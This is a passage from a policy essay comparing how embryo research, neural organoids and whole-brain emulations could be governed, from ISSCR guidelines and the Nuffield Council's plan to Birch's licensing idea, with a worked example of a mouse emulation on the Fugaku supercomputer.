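Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. These details come from *Otroci po naročilu* ("Children to order"), a Slovenian article on Bibaleze.si that relays American and British press reports. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a clinical trial. If he keeps that promise, outsiders will have advance warning, unlike in 2018.

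Neither company is known to have started a pregnancy, so both have so far stayed within the moratorium. The moratorium itself is probably only a small part of the reason. The technique is not ready, and Congress has for years barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application to test it in people. That ban closes the only lawful route to a trial in the United States but does not restrict privately funded laboratory research. Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the ban, so her company is treating the law as the real obstacle.

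The other way round a national ban is to leave the country. Preventive has reportedly considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, and Charo now fears "genome-editing tourism". John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, treated a patient in Mexico using a technique for replacing faulty mitochondria that was banned in the United States. He still had to find a clinic there, whereas a company with a finished brain emulation could send the files to a foreign data centre and run them without its staff travelling.

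## Proposals for research that might create sentience

The rules on embryo research can mostly leave out the question of suffering, because nobody keeps an embryo in a laboratory long enough for it to grow a nervous system. Expert bodies have spent several years discussing whether neural organoids, which are lentil-sized cultures of brain cells, could ever feel anything. No official body seems to have had the same discussion about emulations, so organoids are the closest precedent.

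### Why ISSCR exempts organoids

In 2021, ISSCR said it exempted organoids in a dish from specialised review because there was "no biological evidence" of any issue of concern, "such as consciousness or pain perception" (quoted in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*). The August 2025 update did not change the exemption.

Biologists have positive reasons to think that organoids feel nothing, in addition to the absence of evidence, which would be a weak reason by itself. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of a November 2025 meeting, lists several. Organoids lack the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, that researchers think mammals need for consciousness. They have no sense organs, muscles or body to regulate. They also have no blood vessels,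 so they stop growing at a few millimetres, when oxygen can no longer reach the middle.

The number of neurons in an organoid is less reassuring, though it proves little about sentience. An organoid can contain one or two million neurons, which is several times as many as the fruit fly in the newest connectome and about as many as a honeybee. Scientists increasingly think honeybees may be sentient, but a bee's neurons, unlike an organoid's, form a working brain attached to a body.

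An emulation authority could not adopt ISSCR's exemption, because its biological grounds would not apply. A faithful copy of a whole zebrafish brain would include the fish's own neural connections, and a simulated body would supply the senses and muscles. A rule that exempted the model until someone found evidence of pain might exempt it for ever, since nobody has agreed what would count as evidence.

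The grounds are becoming weaker even for organoids. Researchers now join several organoids into "assembloids", in which signals pass from one part to the next. KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) reports that Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford has linked four of them to model the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain. The lawyer Alta Charo says this network lacks the circuitry to feel pain, although its existence alone may alarm the public. She is probably right on both points, but it would still be reasonable for a committee to review such a project before it starts. A rule covering any model of the circuits that respond to injury would ensure that review.

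Transplanting an organoid into an animal gives it the blood supply and sensory input it lacks in a dish. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, describes an experiment in which Konstantin Kaganovsky and colleagues genetically altered mice so that much of the cortex and hippocampus would not develop, then put human organoids in the empty space. Caroline Montojo, president of the Dana Foundation, describes what appears to be the same study in *From Principles to Practice* (2026) and reports that the tissue grew extensively and formed connections with the animals' nervous systems.

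ISSCR leaves transplants of human tissue into animals to the committee that oversees animal experiments, with an extra expert present. Participants at Asilomar saw a difficulty with this, because such committees judge how much suffering is acceptable in a species whose capacities they already know, and a mouse with human tissue in place of much of its cortex may not have an ordinary mouse's capacities. Sandberg's principle of analogy has the same problem, because an emulated mouse that a laboratory has altered has no living equivalent to compare it with.

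Some bodies have been more cautious than ISSCR. HYBRIDA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of organoids, names complex neural organoids as a priority for specific ethical review because consciousness or suffering may emerge in them. China's national ethics committee issued guidelines for organoid research in April 2025. They call for specialised committees and recommend that researchers look for signs of consciousness by recording the tissue's electrical activity and checking the results against other biological markers. These may be the first such guidelines anywhere, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' May 2026 report, *Neural organoids*. The guidelines set no numerical thresholds, so a Chinese committee that finds rhythmic activity in an organoid must decide for itself whether to act.

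### What the Asilomar meeting wanted

Pașca convened the November 2025 meeting with Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who had criticised ISSCR in 2021 for dropping its limit on embryo research. Seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers attended, according to the Dana Foundation (2026). The organisers chose Asilomar, in California, because scientists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering.

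The participants first complained that ISSCR was slow. It had substantially revised its guidelines three times in 18 years, and several people doubted that it would revisit organoids often enough. This criticism is a little harsh, because the society changed its rules on embryo models two months after its working group proposed the change. It could presumably act as quickly on organoids, but nobody outside the society can require it to.

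Several participants also thought sentience might fall outside ISSCR's expertise. This is a good point, because someone who knows how to grow neurons does not necessarily know when a network of them might feel something. A society of emulation researchers would have the same gap and would need people who study consciousness and animal pain. ISSCR's policy director heard the criticism at the meeting, as did Insoo Hyun, the bioethicist who had chaired its subcommittee on organoids for the 2021 guidelines.

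The most practical complaint was that nobody knows how much organoid research there is. Each university committee sees only its own researchers' proposals, and there is no central record. The Asilomar Conference report slightly overstates what ISSCR asks for when it describes organoid work in a dish as subject to reporting. Under the ISSCR guidelines, this work needs only ordinary laboratory approvals, so a university's stem cell committee may never hear of it.

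Participants proposed a body that would track the field's direction through publications, conferences and funding. It could compare organoids with simple animals that are probably sentient, and look for sustained rhythmic activity or responses to stimuli. It could also decide in advance which combination of size, complexity and function would make ethical review compulsory. Such a threshold would suit emulation well, because a laboratory could check its plans against it before building anything. But the report leaves the theory behind such thresholds to a separate academic discussion, so that it doesn't delay the guidelines. The first guidelines may well cover donors' consent in more detail than sentience.

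One participant warned against repeating what happened with genome editing. Several organisations had studied it from 2015 onwards and produced overlapping advice, but few, if any, still gave it continuous attention. Organoid research will go on for decades, so the participants wanted a permanent arrangement.

The seven working groups generally preferred guidance to binding regulation, and wanted it to be "light touch" so that scientists would not see it as a hurdle. One reasonable argument for this is that no one can yet say which capacities a law should protect. Another is that countries disagree about related matters such as experiments on monkeys, which some treat as a national priority and others are moving to ban. But many participants do this research or speak for patients waiting for treatments, so they had little to gain from a regulator with the power to stop the research.

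They recognised that guidance works only if people choose to follow it. They suggested that journals could ask for proof of ethical review, funders could make compliance a condition of grants, and professional societies could require it of their members. Most of these measures resemble those that already support ISSCR's guidelines, and they would have the same limited effect on a private company. Some participants thought the new body should recommend regulation if guidance proved insufficient, but should not become a regulator itself.

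The participants left most questions about the body open. They did not settle whether to create a new organisation or use an existing one, who would choose its members, whom it would answer to, how often it would meet, who would pay for it, or what should happen if experts in different regions reached different conclusions. The project began with complaints about ISSCR's speed, but it is not moving very fast itself. The report recommends a process of two to three years to draft guidelines and design a permanent structure. In October 2026, eleven months after the meeting, Montojo described the Dana Foundation's next step as helping to "catalyze a collaborative effort".

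### The Nuffield Council's plan for Britain

The Nuffield Council had an easier task because it was advising only one country. Emily Jackson, a law professor, chaired its working group, which included Madeline Lancaster, who was first author on the 2013 study that introduced neural organoids.

The group found that no UK statute covers making or using an organoid. The Human Tissue Act 2004, passed after scandals over hospitals keeping organs without proper consent, does not extend to material that scientists make from human cells outside the body. The Health Research Authority (HRA), a public body that oversees health research, has a say if a project involves people or their tissue, but it does not regulate the "scientific or technical aspects" (HRA, 2026). Universities, their ethics committees and tissue banks therefore make most decisions, and some of the people responsible told the group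 they lacked confidence in making them.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics nevertheless advised against legislating now. It concluded that organoids are models of brain tissue, not brains, and lack the complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. The country's neuroscientists, who have an interest in that conclusion, support it, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026).

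The Council thinks the answer might change. An early law could restrict harmless work, but a late one might be a rushed response to a scandal. The Council therefore asks ministers to plan how they could quickly bring a new biotechnology under statutory control. It also warns against passing a separate law for each technology, because a related technology with the same problems could be left out. Brain emulation could easily be left out, since a law about "biotechnologies" might not cover a computer program.

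The Council wants tissue banks, regulators, funders, journal editors and scientists to write best-practice guidance together. The guidance would define sentience for this purpose and list features that may indicate it is developing. Finding one would lead to closer ethical scrutiny but would not require the research to stop.

The Council also asks every research institution, including companies, to log its organoid projects and update the entries when plans change. It sees a strong case for a national register, but admits that no existing body is an obvious choice to run one and that nobody could force laboratories to contribute without a new law. For emulation, logging would be an easy first step. A university could start next month by asking each team which animal it is modelling, which data it uses and whether the model includes circuits that respond to injury.

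Another recommendation is that British tissue banks, which control access to the material, should refuse to send it abroad for research that would be unlawful or unethical in the UK. The Council had heard that banks sometimes feel unable to justify such a refusal, and published guidance would give them something to cite.

The plan is weak where its two stages connect. The Council would reconsider legislation if organoids began to show evidence of emerging sentience, but nobody has yet written the guidance that would define such evidence. The report also says that more of this research is moving into the private sector, which may lack established ethical review. A company that found possible signs of sentience in its organoids might have no ethics committee to tell, and would have no legal duty to tell anyone else.

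The alliance that will write the voluntary guidance already exists. Attendees at a meeting in July 2026 agreed to set it up, and the Council announced it on 29 October in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). Its members include the Human Tissue Authority, the HRA and two bodies concerned with animal research. The alliance has an established organisation to run it, whereas the proposed national committee for embryo models has apparently been unable to find the money to start.

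### Four proposals for software

The alliance will look at organoids combined with computers, but not at brain models that are only software. The main proposals on sentient software have come from individual scholars and one foundation, Carboncopies, which has an ethics framework for emulation. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), ask organisations to commit to five principles. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues for codes of practice and licensing in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, called for a worldwide moratorium in *Artificial Suffering* (2021).

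| Proposal | Who administers it | What triggers it | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carboncopies' framework | Researchers themselves | Working on brain emulation | None |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles | Each organisation, with advice from outside experts | Studying conscious AI, or doing work that might create it | Criticism for breaking a public promise |
| Birch's licensing scheme | A public authority | Trying to create software that may be sentient, or running even a small risk of doing so | Refusal or loss of the licence |
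| Metzinger's moratorium | Governments, acting together | Research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | Left for governments to decide |

Carboncopies concentrates on emulation, while the other three are mainly about artificial consciousness in general. Much of its framework concerns people who might one day have their own brains copied, and it is less help in deciding whether a simulated mouse may be hurt. Critics can also fairly object that an organisation that wants emulation to succeed is unlikely to look hard for reasons to stop it. Supporters can reply that hardly anyone outside such a small field knows enough to write its rules, and that ISSCR's guidelines came from enthusiasts too. But universities and funders enforce ISSCR's guidelines, and nobody appears to enforce Carboncopies'.

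An organisation that accepts Butlin and Lappas's principles would study AI consciousness mainly to prevent mistreatment and to understand the risks and benefits. It would try to build a conscious system only if doing so would contribute significantly to those aims and the organisation had effective ways to limit suffering. It would move in phases towards systems that were more likely to be conscious, and consult outside experts about whether to continue. It would share its findings unless they could help irresponsible people, and it would avoid overconfident claims in public.

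The phased approach comes close to requiring outside approval. A laboratory with a zebrafish model could run it with the injury input disconnected, show the results to outside experts, and then consider connecting the input. The laboratory would still make the final decision, so the experts could advise against connecting the input but could not prevent it.

Researchers can also easily claim to have followed general principles. He Jiankui told Charo that he had met every criterion in reports far more detailed than these, and a company could just as easily decide that its own ways of limiting suffering were effective. Butlin and Lappas can answer that employees and journalists can hold a company to a public commitment, which it can make without waiting for a legislature. They also address developers who have no interest in consciousness but might create it by accident. These are good reasons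 to adopt the principles now, but the organisations that do so will probably be the careful ones.

Metzinger proposes a moratorium until 2050 on research that might create sentience. Software is easy to copy, so a mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale before anyone recognised it. He would therefore stop the research before working out any exceptions.

One objection is that a ban would prevent experiments that might show which systems can suffer. Metzinger partly answers this by proposing a research programme to refine the ban. The ban could end before 2050 or continue beyond it. Much of this research is conceptual and does not require building a conscious machine. He suggests, for example, that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, is in states that feel bad, and cannot recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the bad states as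 its own.

If he is right, a designer could prevent suffering by reliably blocking any one of the four. A laboratory that leaves out the injury input is trying to do something like this by blocking the bad states, but it can't be sure that a model fish has no other way to feel bad.

The word "knowingly" raises a harder problem. Mineault is sure that today's virtual flies are not conscious, so a team that shared his view would not knowingly be risking anything, while a more cautious team with the same model would have to stop. A statute would do better to list the models it covers, to avoid rewarding researchers for certainty.

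Birch thinks experts will probably go on disagreeing about sentience, and asks which precautions a society can justify in the meantime. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An emulated mouse would probably qualify, because reviewers could use what scientists know about living mice to judge why it might be sentient and what might harm it. A chatbot that complains of pain is a harder case, because it has learned from human writing how people complain.

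In Birch's scheme, experts advise on which possibilities are realistic, and panels of ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate. He thinks AI regulation should go further than the risks from current technology require, because rules just strong enough for today's systems may be too weak by the time they take effect. A company that tries to create a sentience candidate, or runs even a small risk of doing so, would need a licence, which would require it to sign up to a code of good practice that includes rules on transparency.

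The phrase "even a small risk" could cover nearly every AI developer, since none can prove that its risk is zero. A regulator with thousands of licence holders would probably inspect few of them properly. Birch's definition partly answers this objection, because a bare possibility of sentience does not make something a candidate. The code could also set much lighter requirements for companies whose systems give little cause for concern. The problem is smaller for emulation, because there are few teams and each can name the animal it is copying.

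### Putting a licence behind a code

Birch's link between a code and a licence could work without the rest of his scheme. The ISSCR can revise its guidelines within months but cannot make a private company follow them. The HFEA can suspend a laboratory's licence but must ask Parliament to change a limit it no longer thinks is right. In a combined design, experts write and revise the code, and a statute makes following it a condition of a licence.

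The statute could be short. It would name the regulator, list the models that need a licence at first, and make it an offence to run one of them without a licence. Parliament would keep control of the outright bans, and the regulator could add models to the list. The code would contain the details that are likely to change, such as which checks must come before an injury input is connected, how long a first run may last, which behaviour requires the team to stop, and which records the team must keep.

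For example, suppose the zebrafish laboratory receives a licence when the code allows first runs of ten minutes. Three months later, another team finds that a similar model learns to avoid a simulated injury after only two minutes. The experts shorten the permitted run, the regulator adopts the change, and every licence holder must follow the new limit within, say, two weeks. Under ISSCR's system, the laboratory could wait for its own committee to notice the finding. If a statute fixed the limit at ten minutes, the laboratory could lawfully continue ten-minute runs until Parliament changed the law.

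Australia already regulates animal experiments in roughly this way. NHMRC, the agency whose committee licenses embryo research, publishes the *Australian code for the care and use of animals for scientific purposes*, and the states and territories give it legal force. Victoria makes following the code a condition of the licence that laboratories need to use animals. In the UK, the 1990 Act similarly requires the HFEA to maintain a code of practice for work with embryos. Breaching that code is not in itself an offence, but the HFEA can consider a breach when deciding whether to change or revoke a licence.

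The Australian example also shows that the design does not guarantee quick updates. The current edition of the animal code dates from 2013, and NHMRC updated it in 2021. An emulation code would need a permanent drafting committee required to review it several times a year, or it could become as outdated as a statute.

Some lawyers would object that unelected scientists should not be able to change a company's legal obligations. The regulator can meet this objection by formally adopting each version of the guidelines before it becomes binding, with a short period for licence holders to comment. This adds a few weeks to each revision. It also provides a check on lenient rules if most of the regulator's members have no stake in the research, as at the HFEA. That check matters more in a field as small as emulation.

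Birch's scheme comes closest to this design, since it makes the licence depend on the code. It also deals with the funding problem that has held up the UK's voluntary code for embryo models, because companies that want a licence would pay to have the code written where necessary. Paying for the code would give companies some influence over its content, so it would be safer for them to pay the regulator, which could then choose who writes it. Birch's licence is aimed at companies, but a statute for emulation would also need to cover universities and individuals.

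The Nuffield Council's plan covers both guidelines and statutory licences, but at different times. The UK would have a combined system for organoids if Parliament later made the alliance's guidance a condition of a licence, but the Council has not proposed this and asks ministers only to study the options. Metzinger's ban could supply a list of forbidden experiments, but it has no procedure for approving other experiments.

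Butlin and Lappas's principles could serve as a first draft of the code for emulation. Most of them would need rewriting, because an inspector cannot check whether a laboratory has "effective mechanisms" to limit suffering. The code could instead require the injury input to stay disconnected until the committee has read the results of the first ten runs, which an inspector could check.

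## Universities: a mouse-brain emulation taken through both regimes

A university team that wants to emulate a mouse needs approval for its work on the animal, but it probably needs no ethical approval for what it then does to the emulation, because research ethics committees have authority only over research on living people and animals.

### Where the existing committees stop

In the United States, an institutional review board must review federally funded research on people. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), which these boards apply, defines a human subject as a "living individual" whose information or biological samples a researcher obtains or uses. The CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* explains that research involving only dead people is therefore not human-subjects research, although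 other laws and a university's own policies may still apply. Someone who left their brain to an emulation project would stop being a human subject at death, before the brain was sectioned.

A board may still review a project that uses data from living people. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, which they derived from magnetic resonance imaging. If an American team built such a model from identifiable scans of living volunteers, a board would ask about consent and privacy. It would have no reason to ask whether the model could feel anything, because the regulations protect the volunteers, not the model.

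Animal committees have a similar limit. US federal policy on laboratory animals covers live vertebrates, and the UK's law on animal experiments covers living vertebrates and cephalopods. The three steps in emulation are recording from the living animal, mapping its brain after death, and modelling, which takes place "entirely in the computer", as Zanichelli and colleagues put it. An animal committee can review the surgery, the electrodes and how the mouse dies, but its duty ends before the scanning starts. A team that downloads another laboratory's recordings and map uses no animals and may never need to contact the committee.

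### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A research team that doesn't need an ethics committee's approval still has to make requests to several other people. In November 2025, a team led by Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in the United States presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex. It had nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and ran on Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer. Arkhipov also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* report.

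The simulation is not a whole-brain emulation, because it leaves out everything below the cortex and the researchers built it from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, not from the brain of a single mouse. GeekWire quotes Arkhipov as saying that simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically within reach, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more data and modelling. The simulation is still about as good an example as any of how a university gets permission to run a very large brain model.

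The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) lists seven funders: Japan's main research grant scheme, Japan's medical research agency, three Japanese foundations and societies, the US National Institutes of Health and the US National Science Foundation. The title of the medical research agency's grant mentions "building a human digital brain", so that funder at least knew where the work might lead. Because the project had so many funders, one refusal would not necessarily have stopped it.

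The computing time, by contrast, came from one programme, run by MEXT, Japan's science ministry. RIKEN, the research institute that operates Fugaku, lists 20 projects that the programme supported in 2023 on its page *Program for Promoting Research on the Supercomputer Fugaku*. One was a multi-species whole-brain project led by Jun Igarashi, a co-author of the mouse-cortex paper. Projects selected in an earlier round used the machine free of charge, according to RIKEN's *Program for Promoting Research on the Supercomputer Fugaku (FY2020-2022)*.

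Every project on Fugaku needs approval. According to RIKEN's *How to Use*, the Research Organization for Information Science and Technology (RIST) manages the reviews. The criteria probably vary between programmes, but the National Supercomputing Centre Singapore's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* (2021), for applicants from Singapore, give a fair idea of them. Reviewers consider whether the research is significant, whether it needs Fugaku, whether the plan is sound and whether the requested computing time is reasonable.

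Under the same instructions, projects may not have military uses and should be "appropriate in terms of societal benefits and values". A reviewer worried about a simulated mouse could perhaps object under that condition, though it was presumably written with other concerns in mind. According to MEXT (2026), reviewers accept about 70% of regular applications to the national computing network, which includes Fugaku. The ministry cites this figure as evidence that capacity is short.

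Once a project is running, RIKEN's *Regulations for Use of the Supercomputer Fugaku* (2021) forbid using the machine for anything other than the research in the application. The centre's director can check compliance, and can cancel users' approval or end their use if they break the rules. False statements in the application are also grounds for cancellation. The regulations cover export controls, network security and harmful content, but not the welfare of anything users simulate. They would still be useful for emulation. If a team's application said it would leave a model's injury input disconnected, connecting that input would depart from the application.

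### Who could refuse

Access to microscopes is the earliest control point. Few laboratories own enough of them to image a whole mouse brain, so a facility could ask about the intended emulation before it started imaging. But only the first team needs the microscopes, because later teams could reuse the mouse connectome, as the Fugaku team used existing databases.

Funders can ask for ethical review at any stage, as California's stem cell agency does. But, as the mouse-cortex project illustrates, a team refused by one funder can apply to another or pay for the modelling from a grant for something else. This would be harder if the largest funders agreed on a common condition.

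Computing time is a stronger control point for detailed models. *CerebroSim* reports that the mouse-cortex run used 145,728 of the 158,976 nodes, or small computers, that make up the Fugaku supercomputer. *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, an online article, reports that each second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate. At that speed, 30 days of activity would take 960 days and about 3.4 billion node-hours. Osaka University's *Call for proposals for research projects using the HPCI System including Fugaku* (2021) gives a limit of 20 million node-hours a year for an ordinary Fugaku project, enough to simulate a little over four hours of cortical activity.

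Simpler neurons need far less computing. The *CerebroSim* model, with nearly ten thousand times as many neurons as the mouse cortex, ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen. Part of the saving comes from regenerating connections from random numbers when the program needs them, instead of storing them all. An emulation couldn't use this method in the same way, because it has to keep the animal's actual connections. A rule based on the number of neurons would require review for a network the size of a human brain with largely random local wiring, but might not for a faithful copy of a mouse brain.

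A supercomputing centre should not judge the ethics of these projects itself. RIST and RIKEN were both partners in the mouse-cortex work, and RIST gave technical support for the run on nearly the whole machine. *CerebroSim*'s corresponding author, Yutong Lu, is LineShine's chief designer and directs the centre that houses it. Any project on that scale needs help from the people who run the machine, which makes the centre a poor judge of whether to refuse it. The centre would do better to ask for an approval number from an outside ethics committee and confirm it with that committee.

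Journals are the last stage, and the journal might not be a neuroscience one. The mouse-cortex team presented its paper at SC25, a supercomputing conference, and *CerebroSim* has seven authors, all of whom work in computing. A rule that only neuroscience journals enforced would not have covered either paper.

### Which society could write the rules

Most people in stem cell research already recognised the ISSCR, so it could write rules for the field. Brain emulation has no equivalent society, but four existing societies could each contribute.

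The Organization for Computational Neurosciences has the most relevant expertise. Its *Code of Conduct* asks people to be respectful, patient and open, and covers conferences, forums, emails and social media. Anyone who can't resolve a problem can report it to the Board, but the code lists no penalties and has no rules about which models people may build or run. It also says that the community's tools and findings should be accessible to all. That principle is admirable for most of computational neuroscience, but the society would have to make an exception if it asked members to withhold a model until a committee had approved it.

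The Society for Neuroscience (SfN) is much larger, with tens of thousands of members, a journal and a huge annual meeting. It already applies policies on animal and human research to work its members publish or present there, so a policy on emulations would be a similar task. Its code for events has sanctions ranging from a quiet word to removal from the event, and allows staff to notify the person's employer. The most serious cases can affect membership. These penalties are for bad behaviour at meetings, but SfN could adapt them for someone who ran an emulation without approval. Notifying the employer would probably be the most effective, because a university, unlike a society, can stop a project.

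The International Neuroethics Society is smaller and brings neuroscientists together with ethicists and lawyers, the mix of expertise that specialised review needs. Its code for events lets it warn people, remove them or ban them from future events, but these penalties would have little effect on an engineer who never planned to attend.

The International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility (INCF) develops shared standards for neuroscience data and software. Its *Community Guidelines* also concern conduct at its events and in the online activities it manages. INCF would be a less natural choice to decide what should be approved than to design the record that accompanies each emulation, for which it would be well placed. This record would state the animal, data sources, circuits included and approval number.

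None of the four appears to have rules on running a brain model that might be sentient. The best arrangement is probably for SfN to publish rules written by a joint group from the other three. The Organization for Computational Neurosciences would know what the models do, the International Neuroethics Society could supply people with no stake in running them, and universities and funders would take rules from SfN most seriously. The group would also need someone from supercomputing. SfN may not think such a small field is worth the trouble. The smaller societies could then start without it, but they would have less influence.

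### A hypothetical project: thirty days of a mouse

Suppose a British university team wants to find out how a mouse's brain keeps a memory for weeks. It plans to run an emulation of one mouse's brain, with about 70 million neurons, for 30 days in a simulated body and maze. The emulation is "closed-loop", meaning that its movements change what it senses next. The project is imaginary and depends on several assumptions:

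- The team already has a map and recordings from one mouse. No such map exists yet.
- The neurons are simple ones, and the model runs at the speed of a living mouse on 25,000 Fugaku nodes. This is a guess. The run would use 18 million node-hours, which is within the older limit of 20 million.
- The body's injury input stays disconnected.
- For the first version, the university has adopted guidelines modelled on ISSCR's. Since ISSCR sets no deadline for committees, the example allows eight weeks for a new project, four for an extension and one for an interim report. The committee charges nothing.
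- For the second, Parliament has passed a law modelled on the 1990 Act, which covers anyone in the UK who starts a run, wherever the computer is. The regulator uses the HFEA's procedure, fees and targets.

The team applies for computing time and sends its protocol to the ethics committee on 5 November 2026, the closing date in Osaka University's *Call for proposals for research projects using the HPCI System of FY2027* (2026). Under that call, applicants receive results in mid-February and projects can start on 1 April 2027.

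#### Under the guidelines

The committee first decides which category the project belongs to. The model is meant to reproduce the organised activity of a whole vertebrate brain, so the project falls into the equivalent of Category 2 and needs approval.

The protocol must explain why the question needs a whole mouse brain rather than a fish brain or only the mouse's memory regions. The team must show that it has run simpler models successfully, that the laboratory supplying the data had approval for its work on the living mouse, and that 30 days is no longer than the question requires. Committee members declare any interests, including shares in emulation companies.

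The committee also needs to know how faithful the model is. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call for legal and ethical standards that include a minimum set of standard tests. They have human emulations in mind and want to test skills as well as brain activity. A committee could also test a mouse emulation's skills, such as finding its way through a maze. Good results would strengthen the team's case by making the experiment more informative, but weaken it by giving the committee more reason to think that the model might suffer.

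Linssen and Koene describe many small choices that affect an emulation's behaviour, including the length of each time step, the number of parts in each model neuron and the numerical precision. The protocol should fix these before the run. A team that changed several of them halfway through might end up with a rather different emulation, which the committee's approval would no longer clearly cover.

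The committee approves the project at the end of December, on condition that the team pauses after ten days to report. The review causes no delay, because the team must wait until April for the computer. The team runs the first ten days, saves the model's state, waits a week for the committee to read the report, and finishes the other 20 days in early May.

#### Under the licence

The team still needs ethical approval first, so it prepares the same documents and waits the same eight weeks. It then names a person responsible, fills in the regulator's forms and pays between £500 and £750.

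Peer review and an inspection follow, as they would for an embryo licence. The inspectors can visit the university but cannot easily inspect the machine, which is in Kobe. A UK regulator would need an agreement with RIKEN to see its records, or would have to require the team to hand over copies.

If the regulator meets the HFEA's four-month target, the team gets its licence at the end of April 2027, about 25 weeks after first approaching the ethics committee and four weeks after its computing time becomes available. The experiment then takes place in May instead of April. Imaging a mouse brain costs so much that neither the delay nor the fee is a serious objection to licensing.

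A time limit alone would not restrict how many copies the team runs. An HFEA research licence can last three years, which is enough for 36 consecutive runs like this one, and the team could also start a hundred copies on the same day. The regulator should therefore license a number of "copy-days". One copy running for 30 days would use 30 copy-days, as would ten copies running for three days each. NHMRC already does something similar when it caps the number of blastoids that Monash may make.

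| | Guidelines | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The university's specialised committee | The same committee, then a national licence committee |
| Extra documents | None | Application forms, named person responsible, peer reviews, inspection report |
| Fee | None (assumed) | £500–750 |
| Time to a decision | 8 weeks (assumed) | About 25 weeks, including the committee's 8 |
| Earliest start | 1 April 2027 | End of April 2027 |
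| Penalty for running without approval | University discipline; trouble with funders and journals | Up to two years in prison |

#### When the team wants another 30 days

Suppose the emulated mouse learns the maze more slowly than expected, and on day 25 the team decides it needs to run the model for another 30 days.

Under the guidelines, the committee can consider the request because the team has kept it informed, and it decides within four weeks. An embryologist who waited that long would lose the embryo unless it was frozen. The modellers can save the emulation on day 30 and resume it later, so they have no excuse for continuing while they wait. The 1990 Act doesn't count time in storage towards the 14-day limit, and the same rule would suit a saved emulation. The Act also requires a licence to keep an embryo, and an emulation law should require one to keep a saved state, since anyone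 with the file and a large enough computer can restart it.

Under the licensing regime, the team can apply to change the 30-day limit if it is a condition of the licence. Kathy Niakan's request to add genome editing to her licence took at least four months, so this team might have its answer in September or October. If Parliament has written the limit into law, the regulator can only ask ministers to change it, as the HFEA has had to do with the 14-day limit.

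In this example the team would wait longer for computer time than for the regulator, unless the limit were in the law. The team has two million node-hours left, enough for about three more days. If the annual timetable stays the same, the next full allocation would begin in April 2028. Nobody designed this restraint to protect the mouse, and it will weaken as machines improve.

### Guidelines or a licence for universities

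The guidelines cover researchers more fully in universities than anywhere else, because a university employs its researchers and can apply the rules to every department. It would have to tell its computer scientists about the rules, since many of them have never needed an ethics committee. The guidelines also suit projects with leaders in two countries, like the mouse-cortex simulation. A licensing law would have to specify which country's licence such a project needs, and a team might be tempted to let its foreign partner start the simulation to avoid needing a licence at home.

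Large computers make violations easier to detect. Under the Singapore instructions, each project's name and the node-hours it receives become public, and users who don't publish a report within 60 days of finishing can lose the right to apply again. A reviewer could compare the hours a team used with the number of copy-days it had permission to run. If the hypothetical team used 18 million node-hours in May and another 18 million in June, someone should ask why. This comparison is the closest thing in emulation to counting the embryos in a freezer, and it works under either regime if the computing centre cooperates.

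A project of this size is also about as easy to stop under either regime, because the team depends on a shared national computer. RIKEN can end the team's access to Fugaku, and the university can discipline its staff. A criminal penalty adds a deterrent, particularly against lying to reviewers.

Neither regime has enough competent reviewers. A university with one emulation laboratory may have nobody outside it who understands the model. One national committee would be better than a separate one in each university, and could later serve as the first stage of licensing. Guidelines can be revised faster than a statute, but this is an advantage only if the society keeps them up to date.

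So for a mouse project on a supercomputer, guidelines would achieve nearly as much as a licence if funders and computing centres insisted on them. They would achieve much less for a zebrafish or fly emulation. A model that runs on a single graphics processor in a laboratory needs no supercomputer allocation and leaves no public record of its computing time. The committee would therefore know only what the researchers told it, whereas a licence would at least make lying about such a run a crime.

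Guidelines are also limited because the work may not stay in universities. Zanichelli and colleagues think that start-ups and focused research organisations (independent teams set up for one large technical project) may be better suited than academic laboratories to building emulations on a large scale. A researcher who found the university's committee too slow could join one, and the committee would have no authority over their work there.

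## Companies: a start-up that says it has emulated a fly

Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its head of engineering is Philip Shiu, first author of the 2024 fly-brain model. The company hopes to emulate a mouse next and eventually a person. Nobody outside Eon had to approve the fly project, whereas a university could have required its own staff to take such a project to a committee.

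### The fly in the video

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video in which a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The chief executive, Andregg, followed on 8 March with *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), in which he called the result "a real uploaded animal".

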